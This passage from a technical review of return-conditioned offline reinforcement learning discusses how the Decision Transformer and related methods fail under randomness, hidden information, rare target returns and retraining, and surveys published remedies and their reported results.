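MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and h_t is the history before step t. The summary z may contain information about what the agent will do, but not about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already imply. In practice, training enforces this with a penalty. An extra network is trained to use z to distinguish the actual reward and next state from random alternatives, and the penalty grows the better the network does this.

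A simpler idea is to limit the total amount of information in z. Yang and colleagues argue that this forces a bad tradeoff, because the limit applies equally to information about actions and information about luck. If the limit is tight, z cannot distinguish one behaviour from another, but if it is loose, z again contains information about luck.

Users can't write a learned summary by hand, so the method has to find a good one. It draws many candidates from a model of summaries typical for the starting state, estimates each one's average return, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. The user no longer requests a return. This reintroduces a maximum over value estimates, but it is taken over ways of behaving that appear in the log, not over untried actions.

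Yang and colleagues prove that the estimated return for z equals the average return the policy will obtain, provided that the constraints hold exactly, the log matches the environment, and training introduces no error. This guarantee is weaker than consistent achievability, which requires the policy to achieve the requested outcome in every episode, but it is probably more useful, because a user can only hope for a good average when outcomes are random.

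The first experiment used the two levers, with the smaller probability ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. Return conditioning chose between the levers at random throughout, as the formula predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. The next experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent may slip sideways. When 30 per cent of the logged actions were random, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as humanoid control. The version that only limits total information also generally beat it when the limit was well chosen, which suggests that the exact constraints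 matter less on some tasks than the theory implies.

### What the remedies cost

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control are both more complex than simple return conditioning, because each adds four learned components to the policy. ESPER also depends on predicting the environment's next states reasonably well. Paster and colleagues warn that adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and that different runs can produce different clusters. Checking which clusters are good would normally require running the resulting policies, which the offline setting rules out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Dichotomy of Control still does not combine the good parts of separate trajectories.

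Russo's analysis contains an option that takes much less work. It rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly marks each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. Conditioning on success then improves the average return, because the chance of success rises in proportion to the return. In the gambling task, the returns 5, 1, −6 and −15 become 1, 0.8, 0.45 and 0. The resulting policy takes the sure payment 42 per cent of the time and averages −1.69, compared with −2.17 in the log. The improvement is guaranteed, so the user avoids the risk of selecting a bad gamble, but the policy changes little from the logged one and does much worse than simply asking for a return of 1, which averaged −0.17.

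Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025) go further towards value estimation in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, which considers games that combine chance with a hostile opponent. In their main example, two safe moves are worth 8. If the opponent makes its best reply, a risky move leads to a position worth 5 with probability 0.9 or 15 with probability 0.1, for an average of 6. An earlier variant of the Decision Transformer labelled moves by their return against a strong opponent but ignored the probabilities of chance events, so the rare 15 could make the risky move look best. Tang and colleagues label each move with its average over chance events, assuming that the opponent replies as harmfully as possible. Their policy had the best worst-case results on average across five games.

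Those games were small and artificial, and the logs covered every possible trajectory, so the result is weak evidence about large problems. The labels also come from step-by-step value updates like those in Q-learning. The transformer still learns by imitation, but the hard part is now estimating values, which return conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Whether any of this is worth doing depends on the environment and the log. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists high randomness as one of the Decision Transformer's two major known weaknesses. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared it with CQL and cloning, and found that CQL did best when randomness was high and the data was poor. That combination fits the lever example, where a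 small amount of chance and a behaviour policy that seldom chose well caused the damage.

Random outcomes alone need not harm return conditioning. Demand in Rawat's pricing simulation was random in every period, yet return conditioning came close to the optimum when the logged prices were sensible. When Rawat made 90 per cent of the logged prices random, return conditioning fell to 86 per cent of the optimum, while CQL stayed near 92 per cent and plain cloning stayed at 95 per cent or above. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of examples near the requested return, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of luck. Still, a user with a noisy log and a random environment would have done better in this case by not asking for a return.

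## Hidden information and the policy's own later mistakes

A log can mislead a return-conditioned policy even when luck plays no part. The people who produced it may have acted on information it does not record, or followed good moves with bad ones. Either can cause errors even when the network predicts the log perfectly, so a larger network or more of the same data would not remove them.

### Knowledge that only the expert had

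*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, perhaps from a private source. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. The log records the trades and profits but not what the trader knew. If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on this log gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. It also predicts that either is certain to make a profit, because every logged trade did.

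A policy that follows these predictions trades at random and profits half the time. Some loss is unavoidable, since the policy lacks the trader's information, but the model also still predicts a profit with certainty after its own trades. The expert's purchases were evidence that the price would rise, but the policy's are not, because it buys at random. The model treats an action it generated itself as evidence of something the recorded expert knew, an error that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call an *auto-suggestive delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

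The delusion matters most when there are further decisions to make. Suppose the trader is right 90 per cent of the time, and that after a purchase a rumour arrives which is twice as common before a fall as before a rise. Write θ for the direction of the price, a for the purchase and o for the rumour. There are two ways to work out the probability of each direction:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

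$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation do(a) means that the action was set without regard to θ. The second formula is right for a policy that bought at random, and it gives a one-third chance of a rise. The first is right for predicting the expert. It treats the purchase as strong evidence of a rise, so it gives 82 per cent. A Decision Transformer receives its own past actions in the same form as the logged ones, so it uses the first formula for both and would tend to hold the share when the evidence favours selling.

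Removing past actions from the input would not fully solve the problem, because a requested return can have the same effect, as Ortega and colleagues point out. A high return in a log is evidence that the hidden circumstances were favourable, but a user's request for one is not. Treating the request as evidence is the same mistake that makes a policy gamble when a user asks for a lucky return.

If the log includes everything the expert used, the two formulas agree and no delusion arises. Detailed observations can come close to this. For example, a camera image that shows whether the courtyard is crowded would replace most of what a human operator knew about it. When the log leaves something out, Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the model's own actions as interventions, as in the second formula. That requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert's choices, and the log alone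 is not enough to determine this. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to make the distinction, but as Douglas and colleagues note, it needs an expert with access to the hidden information.

### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert, which is to train the model on records of its own actions and their results. In their test game, a padlock has 15 switches and opens when they match a secret code. Ten digits of the code stay the same from game to game, and the other five are random. The logged experts know the full code, so they flip only the wrong switches and never need more than 15 moves.

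A small transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed digits but has to guess the other five. In the log, the lock always opened once an expert had finished flipping switches. The model therefore predicts that its own guesses will open the lock too, even though it may need to go back and try other combinations.

Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion by comparing the model's predicted probability that the lock would open with the correct probability. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model trained on its own games, with failures labelled as failures.

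The model's success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Retraining corrected the model's predictions about its own actions but could not supply the missing digits. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so the expert games were very useful despite the delusion they caused.

The remedy works because the model's guesses are unrelated to the hidden digits, so the two are no longer linked in the new data. In the trading example, purchases in the new log would make a profit half the time. Collecting such data requires acting in the real environment or a faithful simulation, with the hidden facts drawn afresh each time, so the remedy is not available offline.

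### Good first moves with bad sequels

A log that records everything relevant can still mislead if the people in it played badly. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose that the log holds 800 games by players who chose every card at random:

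| First card | Games | Wins | Share of all wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 400 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Heart | 400 | 200 | 2/3 |

The best first card is a diamond, but a policy conditioned on winning plays it only a third of the time, because most of the logged players who started with a diamond spoiled their chances by playing a heart later. But every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more, so after a first diamond the policy plays diamonds and wins every time. It therefore chooses its first card as if its later moves will be as poor as those in the data. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. It makes a policy too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

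The conditioned policy wins two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the logged players. A policy that chose the card with the higher win rate in the log would always start with a heart and win only half. Q-learning would solve the game, because its update values each move as if the best possible moves followed.

### Conditioning on success and retraining

Retraining can correct this error too. Let R be 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. Douglas and colleagues define an operation 𝒢 that turns one policy into another:

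$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = P_\pi(a \mid s, R = 1)$$

In practice, this means running the policy π, keeping the successful episodes and training a new policy to imitate them. One could also keep all the episodes, label them by outcome and then ask for success, which gives the same policy if the network fits the data exactly. Working through the card game with exact probabilities gives the following results:

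| Rounds of retraining | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The first round makes the opening worse but corrects the later moves. From then on, a first diamond always leads to a win in the new data, so the share of first diamonds grows.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the operation converges to an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible chance of success. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a reward of 0 or 1 that depends only on the final state and action. It also assumes that the starting policy has *full support*, meaning that it gives every action a nonzero probability in every state, and that each round of conditioning is exact, with no sampling or training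 error.

With a single decision, the proof is short. After k rounds, the relative probability of two actions is

$$\frac{\pi_k(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_k(a_2 \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_0(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_0(a_2 \mid s)} \left(\frac{P(R=1 \mid s,a_1)}{P(R=1 \mid s,a_2)}\right)^k$$

If a₁ succeeds more often, the ratio grows without limit, however rare a₁ was at the start. Full support is necessary because an action with zero probability would stay at zero. For longer tasks, the argument works backwards from the last step. Once the later actions are nearly optimal, the success rate after each earlier action reflects good play from then on, and the same reasoning applies to the earlier steps.

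The published proof describes the final policy in terms of the best fixed sequences of actions, which is too simple if the best later move depends on the outcome of a chance event. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already given a more general proof, for an algorithm that weights each logged action by the return that followed it. Each round multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, as in Russo's formula for conditioning on success, except that Q and V are average returns instead of chances of success. When the only reward is a final 0 or 1, the average return equals the chance of success, and the update is identical to 𝒢. The paper proves that the value of a state never falls from one round to the next and that the policy converges to an optimum, even in random environments. The result also covers ordinary returns, provided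 that a linear rescaling has made the rewards positive.

Retraining can therefore succeed in some cases where no single request works. With the levers that pay with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the policy pulls the good lever only half the time after one round of conditioning, but 99 per cent of the time after a second. Progress is very slow when the actions are nearly equal, as with Russo's two levers. Raising the better lever's share of pulls from 50 to 99 per cent would take 230 rounds.

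Finite data are a bigger problem for long tasks. If the card game had 21 rounds and required 21 diamonds, random play would produce that sequence about once in two million games. A log of ten thousand games would almost certainly contain no wins, so the policy would be retrained only on losses after a first diamond. The theorem would still hold for exact probabilities but would be little help to anyone with a real log.

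Douglas and colleagues also tried retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, and then twice retrained it on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw ½:

| Stage | Moving first, asked to win | Moving second, asked to win | Moving first, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
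| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

A model trained on the games of a policy that tried to win should play like that policy even without a request, and the last column tests this. After one round, the model scored 0.73, close to the earlier policy's 0.71. Most of the improvement came in the first round, but the measured incoherence did not fall steadily. For the player moving first, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit, but the experiment is much better evidence that retraining improves play than that it removes incoherence.

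### When retraining stops short of the optimum

Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, also retrains a policy on its own behaviour, but it may never reach the best policy. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a task that has one step, two actions and two goals. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The user asks for the two goals equally often. The best policy always takes the action that matches the request and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

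Suppose the agent starts with this best policy. It takes each action half the time overall, because the requests are evenly split. The algorithm then relabels every run with the goal it reached and pools all the runs. Among the runs that reached the first goal, 60 per cent took the matching action and 40 per cent took the other one. The retrained policy copies those proportions, so its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Further rounds produce the same policy.

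The pooling causes the failure. If the agent instead keeps only the runs that reached the goal the user had asked for, the correct action becomes 1.5 times as likely, relative to the wrong one, in each round. Starting from random choices, the two procedures give these probabilities for the correct action:

| Rounds | Relabel and pool every run | Keep only runs that met their request |
|---|---|---|
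| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Pooling discards the information about which request each run was given, so the progress from earlier rounds averages out. The return falls in Eysenbach and colleagues' two-task problem for the same reason.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping only the runs that met their own request turns the algorithm into reward-weighted regression, which converges. This throws away most of the data, so learning is slower. Relabelling every run uses all the data and still reaches the optimum when actions have fixed outcomes. The paper also proves that the result is close to optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. In the two-goal task, if each action reached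 its own goal 99 per cent of the time, the pooled policy would succeed 98 per cent of the time, about one percentage point below the best possible.

Selecting the best runs by rank causes a different problem. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyses a search method that tests a sample of solutions, keeps the top percentage and concentrates the next sample on those, which is repeated percentile cloning. The paper shows that when scores are noisy, the method optimises a quantile of the score rather than its mean.

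Suppose a log contains equal numbers of a safe action that always returns 1 and a gamble that returns 2 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages only 0.4, but winning gambles make up the top 10 per cent of the log, so a policy that imitates those runs always gambles. If the policy imitates the top half instead, it chooses the safe action 80 per cent of the time after one round and 92 per cent after two. Keeping the top 10 per cent favours the action with the higher 90th percentile, and keeping the top half favours the one with the higher median, regardless of their means. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that optimises the expected value.

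These results are compatible with the convergence theorem because they drop different assumptions of the theorem. The theorem requires the definition of success to stay the same in every round. When success means scoring in a top percentage of runs, the score required changes as the policy changes, and a run's rank doesn't measure how often the same action fails. The theorem also requires each new policy to learn from runs generated for the same request, and pooling runs across requests violates this. Even when both conditions hold, a user who defines success as winning the top prize in a bad gamble will end up with a policy that always takes the gamble.

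The 2019 upside-down agents set their requests near the top of their recent results. Štrupl and colleagues' 2025 analysis explains why this could help or hurt. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the stored runs eventually all have a return of 1, every request is for 1, and the process behaves like reward-weighted regression. If high returns are rare and attempts to get them often end badly, requesting them can steer the agent away from moderate returns that would be better on average.

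### The Online Decision Transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, turned this kind of retraining into a practical system. It starts as a Decision Transformer trained on a fixed log. The algorithm stores the log's highest-return trajectories in a buffer and then repeats four steps:

1. Run one episode with a high target return, sampling actions at random from the policy's predictions.
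2. Replace the target returns in the record with the returns-to-go that the agent actually obtained.
3. Add the trajectory to the buffer and remove the oldest one.
4. Train on stretches of the stored trajectories, with 300 updates before the next episode.

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for continuous controls, so it would not try anything new unless its situation changed. The online version predicts a mean and a spread for each action. Its training keeps the randomness, averaged over a stretch of steps, above a set minimum, so the policy can be precise where precision matters and more varied elsewhere. A version without this randomness became unstable during online training. Without the relabelling in step 2, performance soon levelled off well below the full method's.

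Zheng and colleagues gave the Online Decision Transformer 200,000 steps of new experience and compared it with implicit Q-learning, a value-based method. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Online Decision Transformer's score for a one-legged hopping robot trained on mediocre data rose from 67 to 98. Over eight datasets of simulated walking and running, its scores rose by a total of 50 points, compared with 6 for implicit Q-learning. The final totals were nearly equal, at 605 and 598, because implicit Q-learning had started from better policies. The hopping robot accounted for about three fifths of the Online Decision Transformer's gain, and on three of the eight datasets its score changed by less than a point.

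These simulated robots are nearly deterministic, so the good results are consistent with the theory. Zheng and colleagues left open whether the algorithm always converges, and Štrupl and colleagues warned in 2025 that it shares the instability of upside-down reinforcement learning in random environments. The algorithm also depends heavily on its initial training. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) tested it without an offline log on a set of small control problems, where it did worse than simple methods that learn a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) adds updates from ordinary reinforcement learning to the retraining. The original design is still used as a base, for example in *OnDeFog* (2026), which adapts it to agents that lose some of their observations.

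Retraining also changes how the policy responds to the requested return. Before online training, the hopping robot's return rose with the target over a wide range. Afterwards, it reached its highest level at a very low target and stayed there for almost any higher one. The stored runs had become similar, so the network had few examples of how to earn any other return. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* notes that the data also drift away from any human behaviour the agent first learned from. During online training, Zheng and colleagues usually set the target at twice the expert's return. No run could achieve this, so every improvement depended on how the network responded to a target that no run in its training data had reached.

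## Asking for returns that are rare or absent in the data

Suppose the delivery robot's log has grown to 10,000 runs, of which 3,000 returned 14, one returned 17 and none returned 18. For a request of 14, the counting formula uses thousands of examples. For 17, it uses a single run, so the policy copies whatever that run did. For 18, the formula is undefined, because P(18 | s) is zero and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero.

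A trained network still outputs an action when a user asks for a return of 18. No training example had that label, so the action depends on how the network generalizes from lower returns, which varies between networks. The user also can't tell from the log why nobody scored 18. The operators may have missed a quicker route, the building may be too large to cross in two minutes, or the score may require driving through people.

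### A rare return in a task without luck

Low return coverage makes luck more harmful, but it also causes trouble where luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which every action has a fixed outcome. The first action earns nothing and determines what the agent can earn later:

- After the good first action, the agent can earn 1 at every step, but the behaviour policy takes the earning action only 10 per cent of the time.
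- After the poor first action, the agent can earn 0.5 at every step, and the behaviour policy takes the earning action half the time.

In both cases, one wrong action permanently stops further rewards. A 20-step episode can therefore return 19 after the good first action and at most 9.5 after the poor one.

Asking for a modest return still makes the policy favour the poor action. To return 3, a run that began well needs three earning actions in a row, with a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A run that began badly needs six, with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. Both figures leave out the chance of the wrong action that then ends the earning. For a return of k, the probabilities are 0.1ᵏ and 0.25ᵏ, so raising the request makes the policy even more likely to choose the poor action, until the request exceeds anything that action can earn.

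With 20 steps, that means asking for a return above 10, which fewer than one logged run in ten billion reaches. For an episode of H steps, a return-conditioned policy needs on the order of 10^(H/2) runs to learn the good first action. Asking for a return of 0 also makes the policy favour the good first action, because most runs that began with it earned nothing, but the policy then earns nothing too. A value-based method needs far fewer runs, because it can learn from separate examples of each step, and about one run in twenty takes the good first action and then earns at least 1.

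Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the problem with neural networks. Their data were random walks by a point on a plane, drifting towards the top right, with a goal region in the centre. They labelled these walks with three reward rules. The first gives 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere. A walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, which has the larger area, so few walks, if any, have a positive return. Neither the Decision Transformer nor the simpler RvS network learned to earn a positive return under this rule. The second rule removed the penalty, which made the task somewhat easier. Under the third, the reward faded gradually with distance from the goal, and both networks performed well, although implicit Q-learning still did better. Return coverage therefore depends on how the reward is defined as well as on the behaviour policy.

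### Past the best return in the log

The original Decision Transformer experiments gave encouraging results for unusual target returns. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range on four Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah and the walking robot. On Seaquest, a submarine game, targets above the best return in the data produced scores above it too.

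The Seaquest result shows that a network can sometimes exceed the returns in its data, but those returns were low. The Decision Transformer's average score on that game was 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance on targets above the log's best return depends on both the data and the network. They tested the walking robot with three logs. RvS handled these targets well when the log contained many good runs. When the log came from an agent still in training, and most runs scored poorly, its performance peaked at targets near the log's best return and collapsed at higher ones. The Decision Transformer's performance levelled off on all three logs.

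This stability may arise because the transformer partly ignores the target return. It receives the return as a separate token and can learn to give it little weight, whereas RvS receives the return and the state together. Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by joining each return and state into a single token, so that the transformer could no longer skip the return. The altered model followed its target much more closely, but its performance fell quickly once the target was outside the range of returns in the data. This is decent evidence for the explanation, and it shows that making a policy more responsive can also make it more fragile.

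ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning is a remedy with two parts. The first shows the network high-return runs more often during training, without discarding the others. The second trains the network to handle requests for excessive returns. The method takes runs from the top 5 per cent of the log, adds a random amount to their labels so that they reach or exceed the log's best return, and penalises the network if its action differs from the logged one. In the robot's log, for example, a run that returned 16 might be labelled 19. The network learns to answer a request for 19 by acting as the operator did in that run.

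When Nguyen and colleagues applied the penalty to all runs instead of only the best ones, results on the poor log got worse, because the network learned to take the actions of bad runs when asked for high returns. Training it more often on good runs did not prevent the collapse by itself.

They then gave every policy the expert's return as its target, whatever the log contained:

| Log | RvS | RvS with the remedy | Decision Transformer |
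|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, agent in training | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Walking robot, agent in training | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Average of nine logs | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

Emmons and colleagues had reported better scores for RvS, but they tuned the target for each task, which requires running the policy. The comparison here is closer to what a user would face if they couldn't run the policy to tune the target.

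A policy kept close to the data by the remedy could still outscore it. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for 2,500 points on the Atari game Qbert, five times the best score in the data, the policy scored well above that best. Averaged over four games, though, it scored 87.1, below the ordinary Decision Transformer's 97.9.

### How a target leaves the data during an episode

A requested return can be common in the data at the start of a game and become impossible a moment later. Suppose that in each of two rounds, a player either takes 1 for certain or draws a card that is worth 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If the logged player chose at random, 10 per cent of the games returned 4, and in all of them the player took the sure 1 in one round and drew a winning card in the other.

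When asked for a return of 4, a policy draws a card in the first round half the time, and four in five draws win nothing. In 40 per cent of games, it therefore enters the last round still needing 4, although no single round gives more than 3. The formula is undefined at that point, even though the original request was well within the data.

Long episodes can produce the same problem gradually. It is easiest to see in RvS, whose input is the average reward required per remaining step. Suppose a user asks a running robot for 5,000 over 1,000 steps, but it earns only 4 per step:

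| Steps completed | Return still to collect | Requested average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 900 | 1,400 | 14 |
| 990 | 1,040 | 104 |

If a robot keeps earning 20 per cent less than the requested return, the policy is eventually asked for 26 times the reward per step that the robot has been earning. The most extreme requests come when few steps remain, so they may do little harm to a robot that only has to keep running, but they could do much more in a task where the last steps decide the outcome.

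The theory covers this case too. The bound on luck requires return coverage only at the start of an episode. A second theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues concerns the errors of a trained network, and it requires coverage in every state:

$$\text{return lost} \;\le\; \sqrt{2L}\;\frac{C H^2}{\alpha}$$

The loss on the left arises because the network only approximates the exact return-conditioned policy. L is the network's average prediction error on the log's distribution, measured as a KL divergence. C limits how much more often the exact policy visits any state than the behaviour policy did. α is the lowest probability, over all states, that the behaviour policy collects the rest of the target return from that state. In the card game, α is zero because of the losing draws, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Where the guarantee holds, the part of the bound that depends on the amount of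 data shrinks with the inverse fourth root of that amount, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

### Does the policy respond to the request?

A policy can also miss its target return by exceeding it. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a Decision Transformer on a simulated four-legged robot and tracked the return-to-go during each run. The return-to-go should end near zero, but for every target they tried, it fell far below zero because the robot kept collecting reward after reaching the target.

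They traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the tokens in its context. The weights sum to one, so more weight on states leaves less for returns. In the first layer, the network put most of the weight on states and very little on returns.

But low attention alone does not prove that the return has little influence. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* examines a one-layer Decision Transformer that plays a grid game with moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, and hitting a wall or an obstacle costs 1. The target return clearly affected the agent's behavior. With a target of 0.9, the agent went to the goal. At 0, it avoided both the goal and the obstacles until time ran out, and at −1, it avoided the goal but not the obstacles. The training data contained no returns between −1 and 0, and for targets in that range, the achieved return did not vary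 linearly with the target.

Joseph then switched off parts of the network. Without one of its two attention heads, the agent hit obstacles even with a target of 0.9. That head gave less attention to the return whenever something stood in front of the agent. The return signal pushed the agent forward, so giving it less weight helped the agent stop. Low attention to the return therefore helped this network earn a high return. Joseph describes the analysis as a proof of concept, and it covers one very small model, but it is a good reason to judge responsiveness by changing the target and measuring the result.

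Tanaka and colleagues did measure it. For each task they chose seven evenly spaced targets, from near the bottom of the log's returns to near the top, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. Their own design gives the returns a separate attention step, in which no weight can go to states or actions. It also uses the current return to rescale the network's internal signals for each state and action, much like the multiplication that had helped in the 2019 systems. The average gap between target and achieved return was as follows:

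| Task and log | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, agent in training | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, agent in training | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

Across all tasks, the new design reduced the gap by about 45 per cent on the robots and 66 per cent on Atari, but it clearly failed in the third row. For comparison, a policy that ignored its target and always earned the middle return would have an average gap of about 29. A log from a single mediocre policy contains little variety for the network to connect with different returns, and a better architecture cannot add it.

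Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, used a wider range of targets, up to the expert's return, and reported that existing models hardly responded to them on HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues had found a close match between target and return there, partly because they used a more varied log and targets only up to about half the expert's score. On the log from a mediocre policy, Yang and Zhang measured a typical error of 29.2 for the Decision Transformer. If the targets cover the scale evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 43 would have an error of about 30, so the target had almost no useful effect.

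Their own method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains a value estimate Q alongside the policy. During training it shifts the requested return by a random amount δ and checks whether the predicted action's value moves in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{sgn}(\delta)\,\bigl(Q(s, \hat{a}^{\delta}) - Q(s, \hat{a})\bigr) \ge 0$$

Here â is the predicted action before the shift and â^δ is the one after it. The training loss penalises the policy when a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or when a lower request leads to an action with a higher estimated value. The rule enforces only the order of the actions by estimated value, so an error in the overall scale of the estimates matters less.

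Averaged over nine logs, the typical error was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT. The return-aligned design of Tanaka and colleagues had an error of 18.6 on this wider test, a much smaller improvement than in their own tests. Some of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage comes from higher performance rather than closer tracking. On the mediocre HalfCheetah log it could score 65, so it could meet many requests that the others could not. When the log included expert runs, its error on HalfCheetah was only 1.2, which is strong evidence that the return can work as a precise control when the data support it.

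Using value estimates does not always make a policy easier to control. Two earlier methods that train the policy to choose high-value actions had average errors of 34.2 and 32.8, worse than the plain Decision Transformer, because they push the policy toward high returns whatever the user requests. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealised assumptions, Q-ALIGN DT also approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. Extreme requests then make the policy maximise estimated value instead of behaving arbitrarily, which exposes it to errors in the estimates.

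Another approach is to check actions at run time. Doctor, a system presented in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), generates many candidate actions at each step from targets near the requested one. It estimates the value of each action and takes the one whose estimate is closest to the request. If every estimate falls short, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

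After removing the best runs from two logs, Pei and colleagues found that Doctor followed its targets more closely than the Decision Transformer did. Switching off Doctor's value check raised the average error on the walking robot from 12.0 to 28.6. They also prove that the error in an action's value is at most the gap between the target and the nearest candidate, plus twice the largest error in the estimates. Generating more candidates can reduce only the gap. Low targets remained hard to hit in a maze demonstration, where targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

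### Choosing a target

Wang and colleagues report that users commonly set the first target above the highest return that is theoretically possible, and that a target that is too high or too low generally hurts performance. Setting such a high target is understandable with a Decision Transformer whose performance levels off at high targets, but risky with a network that responds strongly to its input.

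A more cautious rule is never to ask for more than the log's best return. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with RvS on the walking robot and found no setting that suited every log. The best target was the log's maximum for two logs and 80 per cent of it for the third. The rule also gives up on exceeding the log's best return, and it doesn't stop targets from becoming unrealistic during an episode.

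The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network that Lee and colleagues trained on many Atari games in 2022, chooses its own targets. As *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains, the network predicts how likely each return is from the current situation, and Bayes' rule then shifts these probabilities towards the returns of an expert:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P(R)\,\exp\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

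R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns, and κ sets how strongly the rule favours high ones. At the robot's closed door, returns of 8, 12 and 16 had probabilities of 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18. With κ = 2, the rule selects them as targets 13, 42 and 45 per cent of the time, and with κ = 10, it selects 16 98 per cent of the time. The rule never selects a return with a predicted probability of zero. Returns are predicted again at each step, so the target can adjust when a run goes badly.

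The method depends on the accuracy of those predictions. With κ = 10, the highest return receives about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest, so a small error in its predicted probability can make the method frequently request an impossible return.

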